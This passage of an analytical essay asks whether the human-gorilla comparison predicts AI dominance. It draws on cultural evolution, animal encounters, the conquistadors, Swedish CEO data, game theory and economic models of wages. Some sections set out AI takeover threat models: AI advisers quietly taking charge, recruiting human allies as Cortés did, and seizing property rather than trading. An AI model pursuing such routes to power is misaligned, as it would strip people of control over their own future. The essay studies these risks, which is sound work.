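Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who worked on the 2014 experiments, gives examples from history in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In the 1840s, ice trapped John Franklin's two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men still on the expedition died. Inuit families lived in the same region using snow houses, caribou-skin clothing and techniques for hunting seals through the ice. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills starved in the Australian interior even though the local Yandruwandha people had shown them an edible fern called nardoo.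 Henrich thinks they did not learn the full preparation, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha.

The explorers were presumably about as intelligent as the people around them, so lower intelligence does not explain why they died. But these were emergencies, and King William Island might not have had enough food for 129 sick men, however much they knew about hunting seals. The stories also involve only humans, so they show how much knowledge matters to people who could have learned it, but not whether a gorilla could have learned it too.

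Tasmania is Henrich's most disputed case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population that he put at about 4,000 when Europeans arrived. By then Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate scaled fish, though archaeologists have found evidence of both in older sites. In a 2004 paper, Henrich argued that there were too few people to keep difficult skills going. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but an occasional learner surpasses the model through luck or insight, and this happens more often in a larger population. Average skill changes in each generation by

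−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

N is the number of people who learn from one another, α measures how far copies typically fall short, and β measures how much they vary. Skill holds steady when the two parts cancel out, which gives a critical population of

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

A population needs about 1,700 people to maintain a skill if α is 8 times β, and about 4,600 if α is 9 times β. A population of 4,000 would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

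The archaeologists' objections are serious. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that environment and way of life explain differences in hunter-gatherer toolkits better than population size does. Bone tools may have been useful mainly for making warm clothing in the Ice Age, and people with plenty of seals and shellfish had less need for fish. Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that models like Henrich's rely on unrealistic assumptions, including that learners can find and copy the most skilled person in the population. If children learn mostly from their parents, population size matters far less. Colonists wrote most of the record of Tasmanian tools during and after a violent conquest, so it may be incomplete.

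Evidence from other islands supports the theory better. In 2010, Kline and Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of tool in larger populations. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But ten societies is a small sample, and Collard's studies of hunter-gatherers found no such pattern. The evidence that people in general depend on inherited knowledge is much stronger than the evidence that Tasmanians lost theirs because their population was too small.

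### Alice, Bob and the case against intelligence

Critics use this evidence to argue that the gorilla comparison credits human power to the wrong cause. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not his own. Bob also benefits from coordination through banks and the internet, on a scale Alice never knew.

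Grace concludes that a machine exactly as intelligent as one human should not be expected to do much better than Alice, because an individual human mind without a society achieves "nearly nothing". Grace also argues that a machine twice as intelligent as anyone else wouldn't have technology twice as good, but would get a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone already uses. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs.

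David Chapman makes a historical version of this objection in *Better without AI*. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. The industrial revolution almost certainly did not happen because people had suddenly become more intelligent.

Chapman is right about the industrial revolution but overstates the case about earlier history. Long before farming, people had used fire, hunted large animals and reached Australia by sea, and chimpanzees had done none of these things. The delay also doesn't show that intelligence was unimportant. If each generation adds a little to what it inherits, an early advantage in learning could take a very long time to show.

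In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing that humans are powerful because of technology rather than intelligence. Human bodies and brains have changed little since prehistory, but knowledge and tools have changed enormously, making modern people in a sense "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors. On this view, AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than those people.

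Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument to shift attention from capability to power. They expect capability to keep growing but think people can stop it from turning into power, for example by limiting what a system may access and monitoring what it does. Many people who worry about superintelligence instead assume that a sufficiently capable system will gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals.

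Comparing ancestral and modern humans cannot show that intelligence is irrelevant, because the two groups hardly differ in intelligence. Tools will always look decisive when the people being compared have similar brains and different tools. Intelligence matters a great deal in a comparison between a person and a gorilla with access to the same workshop.

### Minds that can use a culture

Apes have lived in human homes and laboratories for about a century, surrounded by the technology that made humans powerful. Yet no ape has learned to read a repair manual, not even Kanzi, who learned to use word symbols. Inherited knowledge gives power only to those who can absorb it, and the experiments with toddlers and puzzle boxes suggest that this takes mental skills that other apes largely lack. Capability includes learning and communicating, so the cultural explanation still partly attributes human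 power to capability, but it changes which abilities matter most.

The AI theorist and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a thought experiment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Yudkowsky describes communication and individual intelligence as causes that depend on each other, so their contributions to human success can't simply be divided.

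He also considers the possibility that the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold a species can cross only once, and that humans have already crossed it. A thousand individuals who could pass on even 1% of what they learned might outdo a hundred million who could pass on nothing. But a thousand who could pass on everything might not outdo a hundred million who could pass on 1%. If so, AI systems that share knowledge perfectly would have a much smaller advantage over humans than humans have over apes.

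Yudkowsky doubts that humans have gained most of the possible benefit from sharing knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly through speech and writing, and a newborn child has to start from nothing. An AI developer can copy a trained system thousands of times, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. He also asks why the printing press had such large effects if the main gain had already come with speech and writing.

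Yudkowsky developed these replies in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. He wrote that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and that a superhuman AI in a human body would likely do no better than a clever person today. In his view, only civilisation as a whole could build superhuman AI, and progress would continue at its gradual pace.

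Yudkowsky answered with the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017. People had built up knowledge of the board game Go over many lifetimes, and no one person could have rediscovered all of it and then beaten the best players. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself, without learning from human games. A single system can therefore sometimes develop expertise on its own instead of inheriting it from a long cultural tradition.

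But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of games quickly and with almost no risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, which also improve with experience but took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. They also note that much of the useful knowledge inside organisations is not written down. AI can most easily repeat generations of human learning in a short time where it can test ideas quickly and safely, which includes games and parts of mathematics but not most of medicine or government.

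In the same MIRI reply, Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. Their thousands of brains had combined so inefficiently that one good brain could beat them. The example counts against a simple version of the group-size argument, though a single coherent plan matters more in chess than in most of what societies do.

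AI copies that share everything may also have a weakness. In 2016, Derex and Boyd asked groups of six people to develop virtual medicines. Groups whose members could always see everyone's work did worse than groups divided into subgroups that had only occasional contact, because members of the fully connected groups settled on the same approach too early. Thousands of identical AI systems might do the same unless their developers made them explore different ideas.

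Grace accepts much of the reply. Her best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting what humanity knows and at coordinating, which could leave them in a stronger position than an argument from individual intelligence would suggest. But she adds that if power comes from taking part in a society, an AI system's power depends partly on whether people employ it, listen to it and let it own things. If its wages go to its owners, it may do brilliant work for years without gaining any power.

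The cultural explanation therefore gives some reason to doubt that one somewhat superhuman system would quickly overpower everyone, but less reason to doubt that a large population of systems would, if they learned from humanity's records and from one another.

### How large a step was it from ape to human?

People also disagree about how suddenly greater capability could appear. Yudkowsky reads human evolution as evidence that fairly small changes to a mind can have enormous effects. By his figures, human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the increase took around five million years. Since evolution can change an organ's size quickly under selection pressure, he argues that size alone was not the obstacle and that most of the difference lies in how the brain works.

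Yudkowsky supports this with an argument about energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If better organisation had made further thinking almost worthless, evolution should have kept the improvement and shrunk the brain to save food. Instead the brain grew, so both better organisation and greater size must have been useful. He concludes that there is no evidence in the human record of minds running into sharply diminishing returns, and that AI could make a similar leap. He concedes that the record provides very little evidence of how large the returns were.

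The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the leap looks sudden because evolution had hardly selected for the abilities behind it. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano points out that chimpanzees survive by doing things that have little to do with designing tools or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if simple changes made them much better at both. Passing on knowledge also benefits the group more than the individual who passes it on, which weakens natural selection for it. AI developers, however, try to make every system useful. If a simple change would make AI far more useful, someone will probably have found it early, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

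Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Brains that evolved to chip stone axes and outwit other humans turned out to be able to build nuclear reactors, so some designs for a mind must suddenly open up a wide range of new abilities. AI developers could come across one too, perhaps without recognising it at first.

Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but far from fully convincing. People overlook simple ideas too. For example, most AI researchers neglected neural networks after a critical book by Minsky and Papert. Ngo suspects that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Modern developers also create most of a system's abilities indirectly, through a training process that, like evolution, can produce abilities nobody was aiming for. He gave a 50% chance that a simple change would make chimpanzees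 or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. He called both estimates very rough.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason to think the human leap was peculiar to evolution. For most of the history of life, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Culture let humans pass on what they learned, so knowledge began to accumulate faster than genes could change. AI systems have never had this problem, because developers can save what a system has learned and train the next one on much of the same data. The change that set humans apart may therefore have no sudden counterpart in AI.

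The disagreement matters to the gorilla comparison because gradual progress would give people more time to inspect and restrict each new system, and to use it to help oversee the next. But even Christiano does not expect much time by ordinary standards. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, in his "slow" scenario the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one, and he puts the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three.

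## Other encounters between more and less capable parties

The experiments on apes and children help explain one case of domination, but they can't show whether a more capable party usually dominates a less capable one. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, criticizes the comparison between humans and chimpanzees for having a sample size of one, and looks for other animals of unequal intelligence that live side by side.

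### Chimpanzees, leopards and moths

Chimpanzees share parts of Africa with lions and leopards. They are presumably better at solving problems than these cats, but the cats kill them fairly often. Chimpanzees would be safer without leopards, so they have a motive to get rid of them. However, they have no weapons that reliably beat teeth and claws, and they have never reshaped their surroundings on a large scale for their own purposes. The essay, written by a self-described non-expert, reports knowing of no general pattern in which cleverer animals are safe from less clever ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

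Carlsmith's chimpanzees and mice are a weaker counterexample than the leopards. Chimpanzees don't control what happens to mice, but they would gain very little if they did. The same is true of the elephants and moths that AI Impacts mentions. An elephant that pushes over a tree may kill the caterpillars on it, which is displacement on a tiny scale, but elephants and moths need such different things that they hardly compete. Both cases are consistent with the view that capability leads to domination only where interests conflict.

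### A threshold instead of a ranking

The essay concludes that there seems to be a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals. Below the divide, differences in intelligence have little effect on which species dominates, which is why leopards can eat chimpanzees, but a species that crosses it can defeat every species that has not.

Readers who replied to the essay disagreed about what divides humans from other animals. Several suggested cumulative culture. Others proposed weapons better than any animal's natural ones, or artificial shelter and stored food, which they said led to the weapons. These suggestions are hard to separate because only humans have any of them to a high degree.

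If greater capability brings dominance only above some threshold, the leopard example doesn't refute the gorilla comparison, but the comparison becomes less useful for predicting what AI will do. Under a simple ranking, anything more capable than people should dominate them. But humans have already crossed the only known threshold, so a more capable AI might be further past it without dominating them.

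One reply is that AI might cross a threshold of its own. One reader suggested that the next divide could be the ability to live indefinitely and copy oneself. Yudkowsky had considered the view that accumulating knowledge is a threshold humans have already crossed, and doubted it. A sceptical reader accepted that view and concluded that AI could differ from humans only in speed.

But a large enough difference in speed might have much the same effect as a threshold. Another reader imagined waking for one day a month while everyone else lived normally, and expected to be overwhelmed by the changes after only a few waking days. People in that position could still learn, but not fast enough to influence much.

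The essay calls the existence of a second divide "a genuinely open question", and its author has seen no reason to be 90% confident that one exists. That seems right, but the lack of any sign of a second divide isn't very reassuring, since the effects of cultural learning would also have been hard to predict, as Ngo suspected.

### Does intelligence help a species last?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions how successful general intelligence is as a strategy. Klotz proposes survival as a more neutral measure of success than technology or control of the environment, which humans are good at and tend to judge other species by. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, have existed for at least 2.7 billion years.

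The cleverest animals don't seem to have escaped mass extinctions. An asteroid impact 66 million years ago killed about three quarters of all species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or water. Mammals survived with modest brains and evolved larger ones afterwards. Humans are the only species to have invented ways of destroying itself, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. Klotz thinks any general intelligence carries this danger, even an AI with the goals its makers intended.

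The comparison with horseshoe crabs is not quite fair, because horseshoe crabs are a whole group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years. No animal in those mass extinctions had anything like human intelligence, and Klotz concedes that a sufficiently advanced species might be able to foresee and prevent an asteroid impact.

A species can also dominate others without lasting long. If humans destroyed themselves in a thousand years, they would still have controlled the gorillas' fate until then. The paper is therefore a better argument against building a new general intelligence than against the fear that one would dominate people.

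Klotz cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which reported that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because large brains go with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. (Among birds, individuals of larger-brained species are less likely to die in a given period.) Slow-breeding gorillas may therefore be doing worse than rats partly because they are cleverer, which a simple ranking by intelligence would not predict.

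### When the Americas joined

The roboticist Hans Moravec used a prehistoric encounter between North and South American mammals to predict what machines would do to people. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought his argument to a wide audience. Moravec wrote that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." South America was once an island continent full of marsupials, including pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When land joined it to North America, he wrote, northern mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

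Moravec expected robots to affect people the same way in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

The exchange of mammals between North and South America could be a useful case because the two sides were fairly evenly matched, unlike gorillas and humans. If a slight advantage eliminated one side, people would have reason to fear even slightly superior machines. The exchange was certainly lopsided. Almost half of South America's present mammals have northern origins, according to *No evidence for niche competition*, and southern mammals did much less well in the north.

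Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, tested four possible reasons for the imbalance with nearly 20,000 fossil records:

- Northern mammals may have moved south more readily than southern mammals moved north.
- Northern arrivals may have produced more new kinds of animal in their new home.
- Southern natives may have died out faster.
- The north may simply have had more kinds of mammal to send.

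The team counted genera, which are groups of closely related species, and found no significant difference in how readily mammals moved in each direction. At the height of the exchange, the rate was 0.65 moves per genus per million years from north to south and 0.60 from south to north. Immigrants also diversified about equally well on both continents.

The difference was in extinction rates, with native genera dying out nearly twice as fast in South America as in North America between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago. Compared with the previous period, the number of native genera fell by 52% in the south and 25% in the north. That left fewer southern mammals to migrate.

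The evidence that northern competitors caused those extinctions is weak. The best-known supposed victims are the sparassodonts, pouched predators that ranged from fox-like animals to a sabre-tooth. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* (Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti, 2022) found that sparassodonts began to decline about 17 million years ago, long before the land bridge formed. Their extinction rate did not rise with the diversity of rival predators, but it tended to rise when some groups of their prey were less diverse. The northern carnivores seem to have filled a gap that the sparassodonts had already left.

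Other explanations are at least as good. A meteorite struck the Argentine Pampas about 3.3 million years ago, and the climate became cooler and drier at around the same time. More than a third of the region's genera disappeared. Carrillo and colleagues also suggest that native plant-eaters were easy prey for northern carnivores because, unlike deer and other northern plant-eaters, they had not evolved alongside them. If so, the northern predators had an advantage, but their teeth or their prey's inexperience could explain it as well as their brains could.

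Moravec's timing is also wrong. The exchange began about ten million years ago and continued for millions of years. Most of the fossils come from outside the tropics, so finds from the tropics may change the account again. Carrillo told Azar (2020) that the idea that southern mammals were less competitive was oversimplified, and wrote in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* that the cause of their disappearance remains an open question. The exchange therefore can't support a rule that superior competitors nearly always win.

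### Who runs Swedish companies

People who doubt the gorilla comparison often point out that the cleverest humans don't rule the rest. Sweden has unusually good data on this, because military service was compulsory and the army tested nearly every man at 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) linked the test results of 1.3 million men to their later careers. About 26,000 of the men became chief executives.

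Half of the chief executives of large companies had a cognitive score in the top 17% of the population. That cut-off is equivalent to an IQ of about 114, which is good but not extraordinary. They stood out more on an interview that rated qualities such as initiative, persistence and emotional stability. When the researchers combined both scores with height, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive, the median head of a large company was in the top 5%, while he was in the top 0.1% for income.

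| Measure | Share of the population below the median head of a large company |
|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Initiative, persistence and similar qualities | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Income | 99.9% |

For every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred men in lower management had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive. These men had chosen business careers, so a dislike of business can't explain why they didn't reach the top. Founders and heirs who ran family firms had clearly lower cognitive scores than the heads of other companies, which suggests that ownership can partly make up for a lack of ability.

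Co-author Samuli Knüpfer told Science Norway that doctors have clearly better cognitive abilities on average than the heads of medium-sized companies. An executive can hire cleverer people and still give them orders, because employees need a salary, obey the same laws and can't easily take the company's assets with them.

The Swedish data are evidence against the idea that a small lead in intelligence is enough to gain power. They are much weaker evidence about large leads, because the whole range of ability among these men is tiny next to the gap between a person and a gorilla. Higher scores did improve a man's chances of reaching the top, but Adams and colleagues describe a good mix of traits as possibly necessary for getting there, not sufficient.

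### A few hundred Spaniards

The European conquests of the early 1500s show that a small group can take control of a much larger population without being innately more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three such conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro attacked the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with a force of about a thousand, captured several ports that let Portugal control much of the trade in the Indian Ocean.

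Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso did not win alone. Many peoples in Mexico resented Aztec rule, and in the final assault on the Aztec capital about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside at least 80,000 local allies. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage and ruled through him, and later through puppet rulers. Afonso also exploited local quarrels to find allies.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as mostly persuading people to obey. A would-be ruler doesn't need to be stronger than everyone at once, because each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

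Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but they did not make the Spaniards invincible. Their guns were slow to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo therefore adds a second cause, skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. This skill counts as capability, but Kokotajlo attributes it to experience rather than better brains. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with such invaders.

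In a reply to the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease mattered far more than weapons or cunning. Smallpox and other Old World diseases killed a huge share of the people of the Americas, who had no immunity. In Africa, where people had immunity, Europeans conquered little territory until the late 19th century, after quinine began protecting them from malaria.

Kokotajlo answered that Afonso had no help from disease, and that Cortés had captured the emperor and won his most important allies before smallpox arrived. Even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, he argued, they would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. Barnett replied that an empire that loses so many people also loses its chain of command, so its remaining strength can't be estimated from the number of survivors. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption",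 then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

The concession about disease was probably worth keeping. In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor and his heir before the conquest, starting the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Mexico, smallpox spread before the capital fell. Afonso had no epidemic to help him, and he captured ports rather than an empire. Several other expeditions in the Americas found little and starved, so the famous successes may also make conquest look easier than it was.

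The conquests still undermine the idea that AI would need an overwhelming lead in capability to threaten people. Kokotajlo imagines one group of humans using AI advisers to defeat another, only for the advisers to turn out to be in charge. The Spaniards did something similar when they broke their treaties and took control of their former allies. The gorilla comparison leaves out this danger because no gorillas ever helped humans defeat other gorillas.

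### Colonies that won independence

Spain ruled Mexico and Peru for about 300 years. Like most colonised countries, both later became independent. Whether this is reassuring depends on who gained power afterwards. In Spanish America, power went mostly to the descendants of settlers, and indigenous uprisings continued in Mexico until 1933, according to a reply to Kokotajlo's talk. In most of Asia and Africa, the colonised peoples themselves took over the government.

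Colonised peoples could eventually end foreign rule partly because they could acquire their rulers' advantages. They learned to use the same weapons, laws and forms of organisation, and in Asia and Africa they greatly outnumbered the colonists. Gorillas can't catch up with humans in this way. People might be able to use some AI systems to keep up with other AI systems, but they can't learn to think at a computer's speed.

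### Corporations

People already live among agents far more capable than themselves, in the sense that a large company can design an airliner and no individual could. Grace and Young argue that anyone who thinks competence plus the wrong goals is enough for catastrophe needs to explain why corporations have not caused one. They suggest that people stay safe by keeping track of which companies are trustworthy and making them compete for customers, and that people could treat AI systems the same way.

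The usual reply is that corporations consist of humans. A company can't make decisions faster than its staff can read and hold meetings. If its managers plan something monstrous, employees can refuse, resign or go to the police. It also needs customers and workers, so it has little to gain from a world without people. Governments, themselves large organisations, can regulate it. An AI system might have none of these limits, and a company that replaced its staff with AI would lose several of them.

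Corporations have not always been harmless either. The East India Company, a British trading business, used a mostly Indian army to conquer and rule much of India before the British government took over in 1858. The company was made up of humans, but it still dominated other humans once it had an army and faced divided rivals.

### The conditions that recur

The table sets these cases beside the original one.

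| More capable side / less capable side | Capability gap | What followed | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans / gorillas | Very large | Domination and displacement | Culture, numbers, weapons |
| Chimpanzees / leopards | Probably large | No domination; leopards kill chimpanzees | Leopards' strength and teeth |
| Chimpanzees / mice | Large | No domination | Little to gain |
| Elephants / moths | Very large | No domination | Very different needs |
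| Northern / southern American mammals | Small or none | Many southern genera died out | Climate, a meteorite, unfamiliar predators |
| Higher-scoring / lower-scoring Swedish men | Small | Top scorers seldom ran large companies | Personality, ownership, experience |
| Spaniards / Aztecs and Incas | In experience, not inborn ability | Domination for about 300 years | Allies, disease, weapons |
| Colonial powers / colonies elsewhere | In technology and organisation | Domination, which mostly ended | Colonies' divisions, then their numbers and learning |
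| Corporations / individuals | Large at many tasks | Usually no domination | Human staff, competition, law |

In the cases that ended in domination, the stronger side wanted land, labour or goods that the weaker side had. It also had large numbers, counting any allies it recruited, and tools that the weaker side could not match in time. The weaker side did not act together. Old quarrels divided people in Mexico and India, and gorillas have no means of organising.

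Each case without domination lacks at least one of these conditions. Elephants want nothing from moths, chimpanzees have no tools that would defeat leopards, and a company that mistreats its customers faces courts and competitors. Capability helps a party meet some of the conditions, especially those involving tools and coordination, but a party can also meet them through luck, as the Spaniards did with smallpox.

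The list is limited because humans were the dominant side every time. It may describe how humans come to dominate others and miss some route that only a different kind of mind could take. But for an AI that began with no army or territory, the route the Spanish took looks more relevant than the one humans took with gorillas. The AI's success would then depend on how many people were willing to help it, as Cortés's allies helped him.

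## Models of conflict, trade and dependence

The Aztecs' enemies could choose whether to fight beside Cortés. Gorillas can't make that kind of choice, bargain over a forest, sign a contract or punish a company that breaks its word. Because people can do these things, the gorilla comparison may underestimate how well they would fare against a more capable AI. Game theory and economics help to show how useful these abilities are, and when they stop being useful.

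### The hawk-dove game

Animals that compete for food or mates often settle the matter without a serious fight. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price explained why with a model now called the hawk-dove game. Two animals want the same prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a dove displays but retreats if attacked. Suppose the prize adds 4 points to an animal's score and an injury subtracts 10. The table shows the average score for each strategy.

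| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (4 − 10) / 2 = −3 | 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 4 / 2 = 2 |

Among doves, a hawk takes every prize, so hawks spread. Among hawks, a dove does better because it avoids injury. The two strategies do equally well when the share of hawks, p, satisfies

−3p + 4(1 − p) = 2(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.4. In general, the share of hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury, as long as an injury costs more than the prize is worth. If hawks become more common than this, they do worse than doves and their numbers fall again. Two players who reason instead of evolving can reach the same balance by each playing hawk at random 40% of the time, in which case they fight in 16% of their encounters.

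The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed toward each other, and whoever swerves loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. A reader of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* used it to argue that the cleverer player won't necessarily win. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel has committed to going straight. The other driver can then either swerve and earn 0 or crash and earn −3, and greater intelligence doesn't improve either payoff.

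Cold War strategists reasoned similarly. Retaliating after a nuclear attack would not undo it, so an enemy might doubt that a rational government would retaliate. Some people therefore argued for automating retaliation. The reader's summary was that "stupid can beat smart". This strategy is impossible in chess and Go, which writers on AI risk often use as examples, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the two can never both lose.

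The result depends on fighting being expensive for both sides. If an injury cost only 2, two hawks would earn (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 each, and playing hawk would be best whatever the other side did. A lopsided fight has a similar effect. A side that wins nine fights out of ten expects to earn

0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6

by fighting, which is better than the 0 it would get by backing down. Its opponent's commitment no longer deters it. With these payoffs, commitment stops working once the stronger side has more than a 71% chance of winning. A silverback that charges a logging crew is about as committed as an animal can be, but the crew may have rifles. The cleverer player can also commit first. Software might even be better at this than people, if others can inspect its code and confirm what it will do.

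The weaker side in the lopsided fight expects to lose 8.6 (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 10 = −8.6). Both sides would therefore prefer a deal that gave the stronger one at least 2.6 of the 4, leaving the weaker one up to 1.4, about a third of the prize. People, unlike gorillas, could make such a deal, but they might not gain much from it. According to *Comparative advantage and AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, a party without leverage might be offered nothing better than a painless death in return for not fighting back.

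A deal also has to last. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that a party whose strength is growing can't easily make a believable promise not to demand more later. Cortés's Spaniards, for example, broke their treaties with their allies. An AI that kept improving would have the same difficulty.

### Trade between unequal producers

Trade could protect people without any threats if an AI gained more by trading with them than by ignoring them. The usual reason for expecting this is comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose an AI and a person can each produce grain or machine parts.

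| | Grain in an hour | Parts in an hour | Parts given up for each unit of grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |

The AI is far better at both jobs, but it gives up one part for each unit of grain it grows, while the person gives up only a fifth of a part. If they trade a unit of grain for half a part, the person can grow 5 units of grain in an hour and exchange them for 2.5 parts, instead of making 1 part in that hour. The AI spends 1.5 minutes making the 2.5 parts, instead of 3 minutes growing the grain. Both gain, as they would at any price between 0.2 and 1 part per unit of grain.

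The theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone. As *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the stronger party might do even better by killing the weaker one and taking its property. In the example, an hour of the person's work saves the AI 1.5 minutes, enough to make 2.5 parts. If the AI took the person's field and put a second machine on it, that machine could make 100 parts an hour, forty times as many. Trade would be the better choice only if the AI would lose more than the difference by seizing the field, perhaps because the person's neighbours or government would fight back.

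People in the same discussion disagreed about whether European colonists traded much with Native Americans. The colonists did, and the fur trade alone lasted for centuries, but they still took most of the land.

### Wages below the cost of living

People could also lose their livelihoods without anyone stealing from them. In a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. In a competitive market, wages tend to equal the value of what one more worker would add to total output. Barnett uses a standard formula for output,

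Y = A × L^a × K^b,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The wage is then

a × A × L^(a − 1) × K^b.

The exponents a and b add up to less than 1 if production also needs something that investment can't increase, such as land. For example, with a at 0.6 and b at 0.3, wages would fall by 60% if AGI multiplied the workforce by ten and nothing else changed. If capital also grew tenfold, wages would fall by 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel that loss.

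Barnett thinks that better technology could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Even productivity growth of 1% a year can't continue indefinitely, because over 30,000 years it would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving quickly, land and energy become the limits. When only humans can do the work, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce. If machines can do the same jobs, however, wages can fall as low as a machine's running costs. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

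This is compatible with comparative advantage, which guarantees some gain from trade but not enough to live on. Barnett stresses that people with low wages could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. A person who owned the field in the example could grow rich by renting it to the AI, while a tenant farmer could never outbid it. People's welfare would then depend on what they owned and on whether anyone protected their right to it.

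### What happened to working horses

Butler expected people to become to machines what horses were to people. Machines have since replaced horses in most of their work, and in 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of horses as a warning to human workers.

Many earlier predictions that horses would become obsolete had been wrong, as *Learning more from horse employment history* describes. From about 1750, English canals let a horse pull roughly 50 times as much cargo as it could in a cart, but they also made transport cheaper, which increased demand. Railways cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

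The internal combustion engine could eventually replace horses at nearly everything, but this took decades. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes early petrol tractors as behemoths that could plough but could not work among growing crops. A 1915 tractor sales booklet assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs. In 1940, 53% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5% had a tractor and neither horses nor mules.

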